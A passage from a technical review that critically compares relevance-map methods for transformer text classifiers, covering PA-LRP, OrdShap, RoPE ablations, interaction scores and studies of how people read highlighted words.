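The table raises doubts about what exactly the experiment compared. Generation and pruning should give nearly the same result if a map has no negative scores. The position-only maps fit this, with an AU-MSE of 3.918 and 3.947 for TinyLlama. AttnLRP's values are far apart, at 8.065 and 4.030, which suggests that its maps contain negative scores. The combined maps should have none under the published formula, yet their values also differ, at 4.915 and 4.082. Perhaps the code keeps the signs of the semantic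 part, or the two protocols differ in some other way.

PA-LRP differs from the baseline, AttnLRP, in more than its treatment of position. If AttnLRP's maps keep negative scores and PA-LRP drops at least some of them, part of PA-LRP's gain could come from dropping them. An AttnLRP map built only from positive parts would separate the two effects, but the tables don't include one.

The good results of the position-only maps surprised Bakish and colleagues, who take them as evidence that positional relevance carries a significant part of the signal. A less interesting explanation is that positional relevance in a RoPE model is half of the relevance AttnLRP assigns to the queries and keys, and summing this over all layers may identify important tokens fairly well whether or not the rotations contribute much. The unrotated queries and keys get the other half, so a map of their relevance summed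 over all layers would be a natural control.

The rule for added encodings is the easiest to justify, but this work includes no test of it on a BERT-type text classifier because all the text experiments use Llama models.

### Llama 3 without fine-tuning

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered multiple-choice questions from the prompt alone and predicted the next token of Wikipedia articles.

| Task | Map | AUAC, generation | AU-MSE, generation | AUAC, pruning | AU-MSE, pruning |
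|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | AttnLRP | 0.365 | 66.399 | 0.354 | 68.856 |
| | Position only | 0.374 | 61.014 | 0.364 | 63.141 |
| | Combined | 0.377 | 61.285 | 0.368 | 63.424 |
| Next token | AttnLRP | 0.559 | 41.704 | 0.559 | 42.003 |
| | Position only | 0.557 | 40.538 | 0.556 | 40.800 |
| | Combined | 0.562 | 40.474 | 0.561 | 40.735 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the combined maps improve AUAC by 3 to 4% and AU-MSE by nearly 8%. The position-only maps achieve almost all of this improvement. They beat AttnLRP on all four measures and have a slightly lower AU-MSE than the combined maps. Adding semantic relevance raises AUAC by only 0.003 or 0.004, so these questions are weak evidence for Bakish and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of relevance complement each other.

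On Wikipedia the gains are smaller, at about 0.5% in AUAC and 3% in AU-MSE. Bakish and colleagues suggest this is because the texts are relatively long, so shifts in relevance affect the prediction less. That could be right, but IMDB reviews are often long too and the gains there are larger, so the type of task may matter as much as the length.

Across the fine-tuned and untuned models, position-only maps beat AttnLRP in 10 of 20 comparisons, mostly on AU-MSE. AttnLRP has the higher AUAC everywhere except on the multiple-choice questions. A user who wants to find the tokens that raise the score most would therefore have little reason to prefer position-only maps.

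Bakish and colleagues tested their method on three sizes of DeiT, an image transformer. When they masked the least relevant patches first, the output for the predicted class stayed 3.97 points higher on average with their method than with AttnLRP. However, AttnLRP did better in half of the tests that masked the most relevant patches first. Positional relevance made up between 9% and 22% of the total relevance in these models.

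### One store or one per layer

An ablation on the fine-tuned Llama 2 removes the separate stores that Bakish and colleagues call sinks. They introduced the sinks so that negative contributions in the final layers would not erase positional relevance from other layers.

| Map | AUAC, generation | AU-MSE, generation | AUAC, pruning | AU-MSE, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
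| Combined, separate stores | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| Combined, no separate stores | 0.759 | 7.124 | 0.758 | 7.158 |

The preprint reports a 7% benefit from separate stores, about the average over the four measures. Its ablation table omits a more informative comparison, with AttnLRP. Without separate stores, the combined map does worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures. So assigning relevance to positions isn't enough to improve this model's map, and can make it worse. The improvement depends on adding up positive parts layer by layer.

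The ablation can't separate the effect of using a store for each layer from the effect of keeping only positive contributions, because the separate stores do both. Testing two more versions would help. One would use a store for each layer but keep the signs, and the other would collect positive semantic relevance from every layer in the same way. If the second did as well as PA-LRP, the gain would come from how the method adds up relevance and not from position.

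## Whether positional relevance measures the effect of word order

The reviews "slow, not dull" and "dull, not slow" contain the same words in a different order. If a classifier gives them different scores, the difference is an effect of word order, and measuring it takes two runs of the model. Positional relevance comes from a single run on one of the two texts, so it does not compare the two orders.

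Bakish and colleagues did not test whether positional relevance measures the effect of word order. They masked tokens and recorded the change in the output. A position-only map therefore scores well if it highlights tokens whose removal affects the output, which it could do even for a model that ignores word order.

### A head that barely rotates

A query or key in Llama 3.1 8B has 64 pairs of entries. The fastest pair rotates by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token. The slowest rotates by about 0.0000025 radians per token, so it takes about 2.6 million tokens to complete a full turn and rotates by 0.03 degrees over a 200-token review. These speeds follow from the model settings given in *Sensitivity-Positional Co-Localization in GQA Transformers* (Rao, 2026).

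If a head's queries and keys are zero in every pair except the slowest, the dot product of a query and a key is practically the same at any distance. The head's output at the last position of a text then barely changes when two earlier tokens trade places but keep their keys and values.

PA-LRP still assigns relevance to the rotations. In the earlier example head with attention scores of 1.10 and 0, the two rotations together received about 0.41. They would receive the same amount if they hardly rotated anything, because the rule depends only on how much relevance arrives at the rotated query and key. Even a rotation equal to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, would get half of the relevance that arrives.

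This follows from the published rule rather than from a measurement on a trained model. But heads that rely on slow rotations are plausible, since *Round and Round We Go!* found that Gemma 7B mostly uses its slowest-rotating pairs.

The rule can also understate the effect of word order. Suppose fast-turning pairs make a head put all its attention on the preceding token, whatever that token is. Swapping two words then changes what the head copies, so its output depends heavily on order. However, AttnLRP's softmax rule passes no relevance to the attention scores when one token has all the attention, so the rotations get none. A ranking of heads by positional relevance could therefore put a head unaffected by word order above one that depends on it.

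Defenders of the equal split can reasonably reply that a rotation close to the identity can still matter. After 44 tokens, the fastest pair has made seven full turns and is within about one degree of its starting point. A head might attend to a token 44 places back because the rotation lines up that token's key with the query, while it turns the keys of nearer tokens away. The rotation is then almost the identity, yet it is the reason for the attention. A rule that gave less relevance to rotations close to the identity would miss this. An equal split at least treats every distance alike, and it has the same justification from Shapley values as AttnLRP's product rule, because the score would be zero if the rotation matrix were zero.

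The reply defends the rule as a way to divide credit but gives up the claim that positional relevance measures the effect of word order. A matrix of zeros doesn't correspond to any position in the text. Whether order matters depends on how the score changes when tokens move to different positions, which can't be determined from a single arrangement.

### Moving the tokens: OrdShap

OrdShap, which Hill and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, does move the tokens. Ordinary Shapley values keep the text in its original order. OrdShap computes them for every order of the text and then sorts the results by where the token stood:

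$$\gamma_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{(T-1)!}\sum_{\sigma:\ i \text{ at } \ell} \phi_i(\sigma)$$

Here $\phi_i(\sigma)$ is the Shapley value of token $i$ when the $T$ tokens are in order $\sigma$, and the sum is over all orders that put token $i$ at position $\ell$. The absent tokens are masked in place after the text is rearranged, so the other tokens keep their positions.

The result is a matrix with one row per token and one column per position. Two numbers summarise each row:

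$$\bar\gamma_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\ell}\gamma_{i,\ell}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\sum_\ell (\ell-\bar\ell)(\gamma_{i,\ell}-\bar\gamma_i)}{\sum_\ell(\ell-\bar\ell)^2}$$

The average $\bar\gamma_i$ is the token's value importance. The slope $\beta_i$ is its position importance, which is positive if the token adds more to the score when it appears later. For the head that barely rotates, every slope would be practically zero, as it should be.

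Hill and colleagues illustrate this with items drawn from a pile: three hats, then a bag, then two right gloves. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after the bag and nothing otherwise. A pair of gloves after the bag is worth 2. This draw is worth 0, because all the hats come before the bag and two right gloves don't make a pair. Leaving items out doesn't change that, so the ordinary Shapley values are all zero.

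OrdShap values come from fixing one word at position $\ell$ and shuffling the rest. If the fixed word is a hat, the bag is equally likely to be in any of the other five positions, so it comes before the hat with probability $(\ell-1)/5$. When it does, the 3 points depend on both the hat and the bag, and the Shapley value gives each of them 1.5. The hat's value is therefore $1.5(\ell-1)/5 = 0.3(\ell-1)$. If the fixed word is the bag, it gets 1.5 for each of the three hats that comes after it, which averages $0.9(6-\ell)$.

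| Item | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Average | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| Bag | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.9 |
| Right glove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One sentence in the OrdShap paper describes the hat's slope as strongly negative, with less value in later positions. This must be a slip, because the definition gives a slope of +0.3 and the same passage describes hats as worth more later.

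The averages for all six items add up to 4.5, although the draw is worth 0, because they are shares of the average worth across all possible orders, not of the worth of the order that occurred. The matrix doesn't depend on the order that occurred either. A draw that starts with the bag and continues with the three hats is worth 9 but has the same matrix as the one above. For the same reason, OrdShap gives "slow, not dull" and "dull, not slow" the same rows for "slow", "not" and "dull", even if the classifier labels one positive and the other negative.

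The entry in the column for a token's actual position still averages over every arrangement of the other tokens. The second hat gets 0.3 in its own column, although it contributes nothing in the actual draw. OrdShap therefore describes how a model treats these words across positions in general, not how the order of this particular text led to its score.

### What OrdShap finds on reviews

Hill and colleagues first checked the method on artificial sequences of ten tokens. In the simplest model, the token B adds $0.1i^2$ to the output at position $i$, while the token C adds 2 at every position. At position 4, B adds 1.6, so a method that keeps the order fixed would make it look much like C. By the definition above, B has an average of 3.85 and a slope of 1.1, while C has an average of 2 and a slope of 0. The estimates separated all seven kinds of token in the test, which KernelSHAP, LIME and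 other ordinary methods failed to do. But the slope reduces B's curve to a straight line, and a token that mattered only in the middle of a text could have a slope of zero.

The text experiment used a DistilBERT sentiment classifier and 200 IMDB reviews. Hill and colleagues treated each sentence as one unit and moved it without changing the words inside it. They picked the sentences with the largest slopes, moved those with positive slopes toward the end and those with negative slopes toward the beginning, and recorded the probability of the originally predicted class. They did the same for BERT models that predict from intensive-care records whether a patient will die or stay for at least three days. The table gives the area under the resulting curves. A higher value means the moves raised or preserved the probability.

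| Data and prediction | OrdShap slopes | Random scores |
|---|---|---|
| eICU records, length of stay | 0.885 | 0.761 |
| eICU records, death | 0.963 | 0.781 |
| MIMIC-III records, length of stay | 0.809 | 0.752 |
| MIMIC-III records, death | 0.808 | 0.783 |
| IMDB reviews, sentiment | 0.883 | 0.870 |

On the reviews, the lead over random scores is 0.013, with standard errors of 0.008 and 0.009, so it could be noise. Hill and colleagues conclude that the classifier predicts sentiment well regardless of sentence order, which fits these results. However, the random scores are a slightly odd control because they all lie between 0 and 1 and so only move sentences toward the end. Using both positive and negative random scores would have been a better comparison, especially for the hospital records, where direction seems to matter.

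A second test checked the averages by keeping or masking the highest-scored sentences, shuffling the text and counting how often the classifier made its original prediction. With those sentences kept, OrdShap scored 0.866 and KernelSHAP 0.863. With them masked, OrdShap scored 0.779 and KernelSHAP 0.766, where lower is better. These gaps are also within the standard errors. The result makes sense if sentence order hardly matters to the model, because averaging over orders then shouldn't change the map much.

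OrdShap is slow. An exact calculation for the six items above takes 64 subsets times 720 orders, or 46,080 evaluations. The faster of its two sampling approximations, which estimates only the averages and slopes, took 55 seconds per review on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 1.9 seconds for KernelSHAP and 0.06 for leave-one-out. Estimating the full matrix took over eleven minutes per review.

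### Shuffled sentences

The only limitation that Hill and colleagues discuss is the amount of computation OrdShap needs, but a more serious objection applies to single words. Shuffling them produces ungrammatical text such as "Slow is very it", which is as unfamiliar to BERT as a review with words missing. OrdShap shuffles and masks at the same time, so a change in the score may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from word order. Moving whole sentences is less of a problem because each one stays grammatical, although a sentence that begins with "But" may no longer follow the statement it contradicts.

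The objection is weaker when the prediction stays the same after shuffling, as it usually did in older experiments. In 2021, Pham and colleagues randomly shuffled the words in the inputs of BERT-based classifiers for tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that includes film-review sentences. On many of the tasks, 75% to 90% of the correct predictions did not change. Pham and colleagues attributed this to superficial cues, such as the sentiment of individual words.

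Abdou and colleagues limited that conclusion in 2022. They reported that language models trained on shuffled text still retained some information about the original order. One reason was that earlier studies had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a word stayed together. They also found that various tasks outside GLUE do need word order.

Whether the predicted label survives shuffling is a coarse measure of the effect of word order. If shuffling lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.97 to 0.60, the label stays the same, but the score that the relevance map explains is much smaller. An average over a test set also gives little information about the few reviews, such as "slow, not dull", whose label depends on word order.

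### Switching off the rotation in one layer

Researchers can also leave the words in place and change how the model encodes their positions. In *Where Position Matters*, Liu, Kong and Liu (2026) replaced the rotation in one layer with the identity, kept everything else as it was, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They repeated this for each of the 136 layers in four pretrained models, using the same 500 texts each time.

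The next table shows where the loss rose. Each figure is a share of the total increase, counting only the layers with an increase.

| Model | First quarter of layers | Last quarter of layers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 79.6% | 6.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 55.4% | 24.6% |

In Llama 2, the second layer alone accounts for 41%. Neighbouring layers can also need different amounts of rotation. When Liu and colleagues rotated only some of the pairs, rotating half was enough to recover most of the benefit in the first layer of Llama 2, while the second layer improved mainly as the share rose from half to three quarters.

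Rao made a gentler change to Llama 3.1 8B, doubling the base frequency, the constant from which RoPE computes its angles, in one layer at a time. The ten layers where this changed the loss most were the first ten of 32. Doubling the constant leaves the fastest pair unchanged and makes the slowest turn about half as fast. This is a different test from removing the rotation, but both changes had the most effect in the early layers.

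Rao also compared the model's internal vectors for correct and subtly wrong versions of the same statement or program. The vectors differed most in the last nine layers, and the two measures' rankings of the layers had a correlation of −0.735. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from one model and 15 handmade pairs, and Rao interpolated the values for some layers, which makes the reported significance hard to trust.

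For PA-LRP, the Llama 2 result is the most useful because Bakish and colleagues fine-tuned the same model. Switching off the rotation in any one of its last eight layers does little harm to next-token prediction, but the equal-split rule does not adjust for this. Comparing each layer's positional relevance with the damage from switching off its rotation would directly test what the rule measures. The comparison should use the class score of a fine-tuned classifier, since a layer that hardly matters for predicting the next word may matter for classifying sentiment.

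Switching off a layer's rotation in a finished model, like other interventions of this kind, gives later layers vectors unlike those they received in training. Liu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training new models with rotation in only half of the layers. When they chose those layers from measurements made early in training, a model with one billion parameters reached a validation loss of 2.758, compared with 2.785 with rotation in every layer and 2.792 with rotation in a random half. So a transformer can learn to work without rotation in many layers, as long as the right layers have it.

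### Content and position in one product

None of these interventions isolates a part of the attention score that is purely about position, and with RoPE there may be no such part. For one pair of entries, let $\varphi$ be the angle between the query and the key before rotation and $\delta$ the angle that the rotations add. The pair contributes

$$|q|\,|k|\cos(\varphi + \delta)$$

to the dot product. The words determine $\varphi$ and the distance determines $\delta$, but the cosine depends on their sum. To divide the result, one has to decide what a score without position would be, and each choice gives a different answer. The table does this for three pairs with $|q|\,|k| = 2$ and a contribution of practically 2.

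| Pair | $\varphi$ | $\delta$ | Equal split | Compared with no rotation | Compared with the average over many distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest pair | 0° | 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fastest pair, 44 tokens apart | 0° | about 1° | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fastest pair, 1 token apart | 57° | −57° | 1 | 0.92 | 2 |

The last three columns show how much of the 2 belongs to position. The equal split can't distinguish the three cases. Removing the rotation correctly gives the slowest pair nothing but misses the token 44 places back. Only the comparison across distances recognises both fast pairs as sensitive to position, and this is the comparison that moving tokens makes. (Liu and colleagues switch off the rotation for a whole layer, which would also reveal the second case, because the scores of the nearer tokens would change.)

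Early layers can also write information about word order into the token vectors. In "slow, not dull", an early layer may use its rotations to detect that "not" stands just before "dull", and write the negation into the vector at "dull". A later head can then read "not dull" from that vector without using position. This may be why late rotations matter so little in most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, and it means that a small effect there doesn't show that late layers make no use of word order. LRP can in principle trace this back, since relevance that reaches the vector at "dull" continues down to the early head, but the share that ends on that head's rotations again depends on the rule.

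For a particular review, it is often easier to test the effect of word order directly. Testing the swapped text "dull, not slow" takes one extra run of the classifier, and unlike a random shuffle, the swap produces ordinary English. If the score differs from that of the original text, the order of these words affects this classifier's score, however much relevance a map assigns to their positions.

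## Why maps highlight the words around a decisive word

A relevance map of "It is very slow." may well highlight "very" along with "slow". "Very" may have raised the score for "negative" by making the review sound worse. Or only "slow" may have raised the score, and "very" is highlighted because of how the network or the attribution method works. The map looks the same in both cases, but a few extra runs of the classifier can usually distinguish them.

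### Four causes

A neighbouring word may change what the decisive word contributes. Suppose that the score for "negative" is 2 for "very slow", 1.2 for "slow", and 0 for "very" or an empty text. "Very" adds nothing by itself, but it adds 0.8 when "slow" is present. One can check for this by removing "very" once from the full text and once from a text that already lacks "slow". If only the first removal changes the score, the map should give "very" some colour, because "very" affects the score by changing the effect of "slow".

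The decisive word may also consist of several tokens. In one of the film reviews that Bakish and colleagues reproduce, the name "Sharky" becomes "Sh", "ark" and "y", so a map can colour three tokens in a row for one name. If removing all of a word's tokens together changes the score about as much as removing any one of them, the tokens are a single piece of evidence, and the display should give the word one colour.

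Attention may also have copied information about "slow" into the vector at "very" in an early layer, in which case raw attention and AttCAT can credit "very". One way to test this is to replace "very" with a neutral word in the text, then restore the text and overwrite the vector at that position in a later layer with its average over many texts. If only overwriting the vector affects the score, the map correctly marks where the information is, but the word "very" itself contributed little to the score.

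Finally, a method can assign relevance to a word that had no effect on the classification. Han and colleagues show maps for the phrase "rare birds have more than enough charm to make it memorable", which BERT classifies as positive. Contrast-CAT highlights "enough" and "charm" most, while TIS ranks "to" first. TIS masks tokens in groups, so "to" may owe its score to groups that also contained "charm". The map alone cannot show whether "to" affected the classification, but researchers can test this by masking "to" alone, then together with each highlighted neighbour, and by overwriting its vector in later layers. If "to" makes no difference in any of these runs, its relevance comes from the method rather than the model.

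Several causes can act at once. The other review that Bakish and colleagues reproduce contains "completely overwhelmed", an intensifier followed by a word split into four tokens.

### The part that belongs to two words

The classifier that scored "not good" at −3, "good" at 2, "not" at −0.5 and an empty text at 0 has a joint effect that one can calculate exactly. The interaction is what remains of the score after subtracting what each word contributes alone:

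$$I = f(\text{not good}) - f(\text{not}) - f(\text{good}) + f(\text{empty}) = -3 + 0.5 - 2 + 0 = -4.5$$

The interaction between "not" and "good", −4.5, is larger in magnitude than the score itself. A map with one number per token can't show the interaction separately, so each method has to include it in the words' own scores. Leave-one-out adds all of it to each word's score, and Shapley values add half, which gives −0.25 for "good" and −2.75 for "not".

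Neither choice lets a reader recover the interaction. The table compares the classifier with an invented one that adds up a fixed score for each word.

| Text | Classifier with an interaction | Additive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 2 | −0.25 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −2.75 |
| "not good" | −3 | −3 |

Both classifiers have the same Shapley map for "not good", although one treats "good" as praise and the other as mild criticism. No pair of numbers can predict the score of every shortened text by addition, because that requires the four scores to satisfy $I = 0$, and here they don't. Even with a free constant, the best additive approximation misses at least one of the four scores by 1.125 or more.

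This also explains much of the context that maps highlight correctly. In "very slow", the interaction between the two words is 0.8. Shapley values give half of it to "very", so the map colours "very" pale, with a score of 0.4 compared with 1.6 for "slow".

### Scores for phrases and pairs

One solution is to score the phrase as a unit. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, did this for LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word and update a state vector. Their method, contextual decomposition, divides the state after each word into two parts:

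$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

The part $\beta_t$ comes from the chosen phrase alone, and $\gamma_t$ contains everything that involves other words. An LSTM multiplies quantities that each contain both parts, so the method expands these products. Suppose one factor is 0.6 from the phrase plus 0.2 from the rest, and the other is 2 from the phrase minus 1 from the rest. The product is 0.8. The phrase gets $0.6 \cdot 2 = 1.2$, and the three terms that involve other words, which sum to −0.4, go to $\gamma_t$. For the network's curved functions, the method averages over the orders in which the contributions could be added, much as Shapley values do. The final $\beta$, multiplied by the classifier's weights, is the phrase's score. For a negation, Murdoch and colleagues subtract the scores of the two parts from the score of the whole phrase, which is the same calculation as for "not good".

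Word scores handle some phrases badly, such as "used to be my favorite". Four older methods scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

To see whether this holds more generally, they searched SST, whose film reviews have human sentiment labels for every phrase, for reviews containing a phrase one to two thirds as long as the whole review and with the opposite label. They then compared each method's scores for the positive and negative phrases using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 1 if the two groups don't overlap. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, against 0.61 for input times gradient, 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.33 for integrated gradients. An earlier method for LSTMs got 0 because it tended to score the negative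 phrases higher. Integrated gradients gave a negative score to 87% of the positive phrases.

The result is good evidence that contextual decomposition recovers what a phrase means by itself, but weaker evidence that the other methods were wrong. If deleting "favorite" from "used to be my favorite" makes the text sound less negative, a negative leave-one-out score for "favorite" is correct, because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a word rather than the word's meaning by itself. The comparison also uses human phrase labels as its standard, so it tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

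Methods for transformers more often estimate interactions by masking words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where masking "never" changes the classifier's prediction from positive to negative. Ordinary word scores give positive relevance to both "never" and "fails". This is reasonable because each word supports the positive reading as long as the other is present. *SPEX* instead assigns the effect to the pair.

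The difficulty is the number of combinations. A 100-word review has 4,950 pairs and about 79 million combinations of two to five words. Kang and colleagues put the limit of earlier interaction methods at about 20 features. SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter, and chooses its masks with an error-correcting code so that it can identify those few without trying all of them. It then describes the classifier as a sum of terms, one for each set of words:

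$$\hat f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m, k\rangle}\, \hat F(k)$$

Here $m$ lists which words are present, $k$ is a set of words, and the sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the words in $k$ are present. For "not good", the term for the pair is −1.125, a quarter of the interaction.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, using IMDB and SST reviews, and on a Llama model, using two question-answering datasets. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the models' outputs for randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods that give each word a single score. Random masks hide about half the words, so this result measures how well the explanation fits heavily damaged texts rather than texts close to the original. By its published formula and settings, SPEX also needs roughly 25,000 model runs for a 100-word review. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it can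 fail if a prediction depends on many small interactions.

Hierarchical explanations also reduce the number of model runs by scoring paragraphs first and then moving to sentences or words. Kang and colleagues point out that the versions they cite for language models don't compute interactions explicitly, so a hierarchy alone doesn't explain why two words matter together.

Interactions are also harder to display than single scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that isolated pairs of tokens may not make sense to a reader, and describes explanations that link spans of text instead. For sentiment, a sensible compromise might be an ordinary map that uses one extra colour or a bracket to mark the few phrases with a large interaction.

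### Two reviews with highlighted context

Bakish and colleagues present highlighted context as a strength of PA-LRP. They show two IMDB reviews, each with an AttnLRP map, a position-only map and a combined map.

The first review praises the police film *Sharky's Machine*. It opens with "Great just great!", retells much of the plot and ends with a rating of four out of five stars. The second is about Kenneth Branagh's *Hamlet*. The writer, who went because he or she was between jobs, admires the acting and camerawork and complains that Branagh deserved more at the Oscars. The review ends by calling the film "one of the greatest films of all time".

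Bakish and colleagues say the combined maps are better at highlighting the tokens crucial to the prediction and the context around them. They add that the combined map for the *Hamlet* review has far fewer artefacts and assigns more relevance to the last sentence.

Two examples can show that the methods produce visibly different maps, and they can suggest what to test. Bakish and colleagues chose the examples, so they can't show how often the difference occurs. They also don't show that the classifier used the context. "Crucial" seems to mean crucial to a human reader, and the discussion of the examples doesn't define an artefact or report what happens when the highlighted words are missing. In the first review, the star rating alone could be enough for a positive prediction. If so, a map that highlights "Great just great!" would look convincing but miss the main evidence.

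The cleaner look may also come from dropping negative relevance, as PA-LRP's published formula does. The *Hamlet* review contains phrases that a classifier could count against the film, such as "It's a shame", and the combined map may leave them blank.

### Removing the context and the word separately

The deletion tests that Bakish and colleagues ran on whole datasets use one ranking for both decisive words and context, so they can't settle the matter. A direct test needs four runs per text: the full text, the text without the highlighted context, without the decisive word, and without either. In the last sentence of the *Hamlet* review, the decisive word would be "greatest" and the context "one of the" and "films of all time".

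The invented numbers below show how far the class score would fall in four different situations.

| Role of the context | Context removed | Word removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the word | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Separate evidence | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Can replace the word | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| No effect | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Removing only the context would not distinguish the last two rows, because the removal changes nothing in either. Yet highlighting the context is justified if it can replace the decisive word and misleading if it has no effect.

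The test should mask words instead of deleting them. It also needs a control for damaged grammar, such as masking the same number of uncoloured words of the same kind elsewhere in the text. In a long review full of praise, masking one phrase may barely change the score, so a tester may have to cut the text to a few sentences or mask all the decisive phrases at once.

The tokens that PA-LRP's map highlights and AttnLRP's does not are the best test of the claim about PA-LRP. If masking them lowers the score more than masking the controls, the classifier does use the additional context. Testing five hundred reviews would take a few thousand runs, which is little compute compared with fine-tuning the models.

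### Full stops, separators and first tokens

Many maps also colour tokens that nobody would call evidence, such as a full stop or the marker at the start of the text. For attention maps, a common explanation is that the weights in a head have to sum to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is useful to the head. A token that occurs in every text and has a short value vector, like the separator in the earlier example, can take this weight with little effect on the head's output. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. A reader who takes a dark colour on a sink in a raw attention map as evidence for the class is misreading an artefact.

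In a Llama-type model, the start marker can attend only to itself, so in each layer its vector is the same for every review and can't carry information about a particular film. LRP may still assign it relevance, and this can be accurate, because removing the marker may change the output a lot. But that relevance reflects how the model works in general, not the content of this review. Comparing the marker's relevance across several hundred reviews would show how much of it is constant. The display could show that part separately, like a bias term.

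BERT's separator is different because it attends to the whole review. By the middle layers, its vector may hold a summary of the text. A method that computes relevance from those layers then has the same mixing problem and can highlight the separator for information that came from "slow".

A map is sometimes right to highlight punctuation. The exclamation mark in "Great just great!" may well raise the score for "positive". Replacing it with a full stop is a better check than deleting it, because the sentence stays intact. If the score changes, the mark matters, even if highlighting it looks odd.

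The choice of baseline can also leave a token uncoloured. Murdoch and colleagues used rows of full stops as the baseline for integrated gradients. A full stop in the text is then identical to its baseline, so its relevance is always zero, even if the network depends on it.

### How people read the colours

A correct highlight doesn't help if readers discount it. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which one participant saw a full stop marked in red but rated its importance at only 3 out of 7, unsure why a full stop would matter.

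The participants saw sentences with coloured words and rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first two studies the colours were random, so any pattern in the ratings beyond the effect of colour itself had to come from the readers or the display. Schuff and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of colour from other factors and accounts for people who tend to give high ratings.

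| Task | Participants | Ratings | Colours | Other factors that affected ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, English | 50 | 7,500 | Random | Word length, sentence length, order of presentation, sentiment of the word, rank of its colour in the sentence |
| Fact checking, German | 25 | 3,750 | Random | Word length, sentence length, order of presentation, position, capitalisation, grammatical role |
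| Sentiment, English | 60 | 9,000 | Integrated gradients | Word length, word frequency, rank of its colour in the sentence |

The maps' colours had by far the strongest influence on people's ratings, but word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that longer words have a larger coloured area, which would explain the rise. In the same study, strongly positive or negative words received higher ratings than their colour justified, probably because participants mixed in their own judgement of what mattered. This bias makes a plausible sentiment map more convincing than it should be.

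Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, studied how the colour of one word affects the perceived importance of the next, such as whether a dark "New" makes "York" look more important. They used 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model, and analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP values.

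When the colours were random, people rated a medium-coloured word closer to the importance of its left neighbour if the two words formed a common phrase. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a dark unrelated neighbour made a word look less important. If people read sentiment maps in the same way, a method that spreads relevance to unrelated words both colours the wrong words and makes the decisive word look less important.

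The details are less certain. The effect of the left neighbour within a phrase had a p-value of 0.038, and that of the right neighbour outside a phrase 0.049, both close to the usual limit of 0.05. With SHAP values, the right neighbour within a phrase influenced the ratings instead, sometimes toward its own importance and sometimes away from it. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as a proof of existence, and it doesn't support a correction that a designer could apply to every map.

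Schuff and colleagues tested two corrections in their third study. One replaced the coloured background with a bar above each word, so that long words no longer had a larger marked area. This removed the effect of word length. The other used the fitted statistical model to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and made their colours paler or darker to compensate. This removed the effect of presentation order, but word length still biased people's ratings in a different way. Neither display eliminated most of the other effects, including the tendency to judge a colour relative to the rest of the sentence.

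Bars seem better for short texts, especially because they leave the scores unchanged. Combining the pieces of a split word before drawing its bar would also avoid some confusion. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations of text should use single words at all. Their data support this concern, but neither experiment tested whether people understand phrase scores better.

Readers also don't seem to find highlighted words very useful. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), which used medical documents, attention-based highlights received average ratings of at most around 3 out of 5, while the predicted probability scored above 4. Most participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, judged highlighting negatively, mainly because it did not connect the words to the system's reasoning. Several suggested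 combining a written explanation with a few highlights. These ratings measure satisfaction, though, and a fluent explanation could satisfy readers without being faithful to the model.

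## Tests with a known answer and the limits of any map

Removal tests damage the text, and nobody knows in advance which tokens the classifier depends on. Researchers can avoid both problems by training a classifier to depend on tokens they have chosen. They can then leave the text intact and check whether a map ranks those tokens first.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with BERT and a BiLSTM. They began with an SST2 sentence containing the name "eastwood". For the same BERT prediction, the length of the gradient ranked this token highest, input times gradient and LIME ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. Because the maps disagree, a developer who suspects the classifier reacts to names would learn little from them.

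To create texts with a known answer, they added special tokens to the vocabulary, inserted them at random positions in copies of real texts and set the label by one of three rules:

- Single token: #0 means class 0 and #1 means class 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 have these meanings only if another special token is also in the text.
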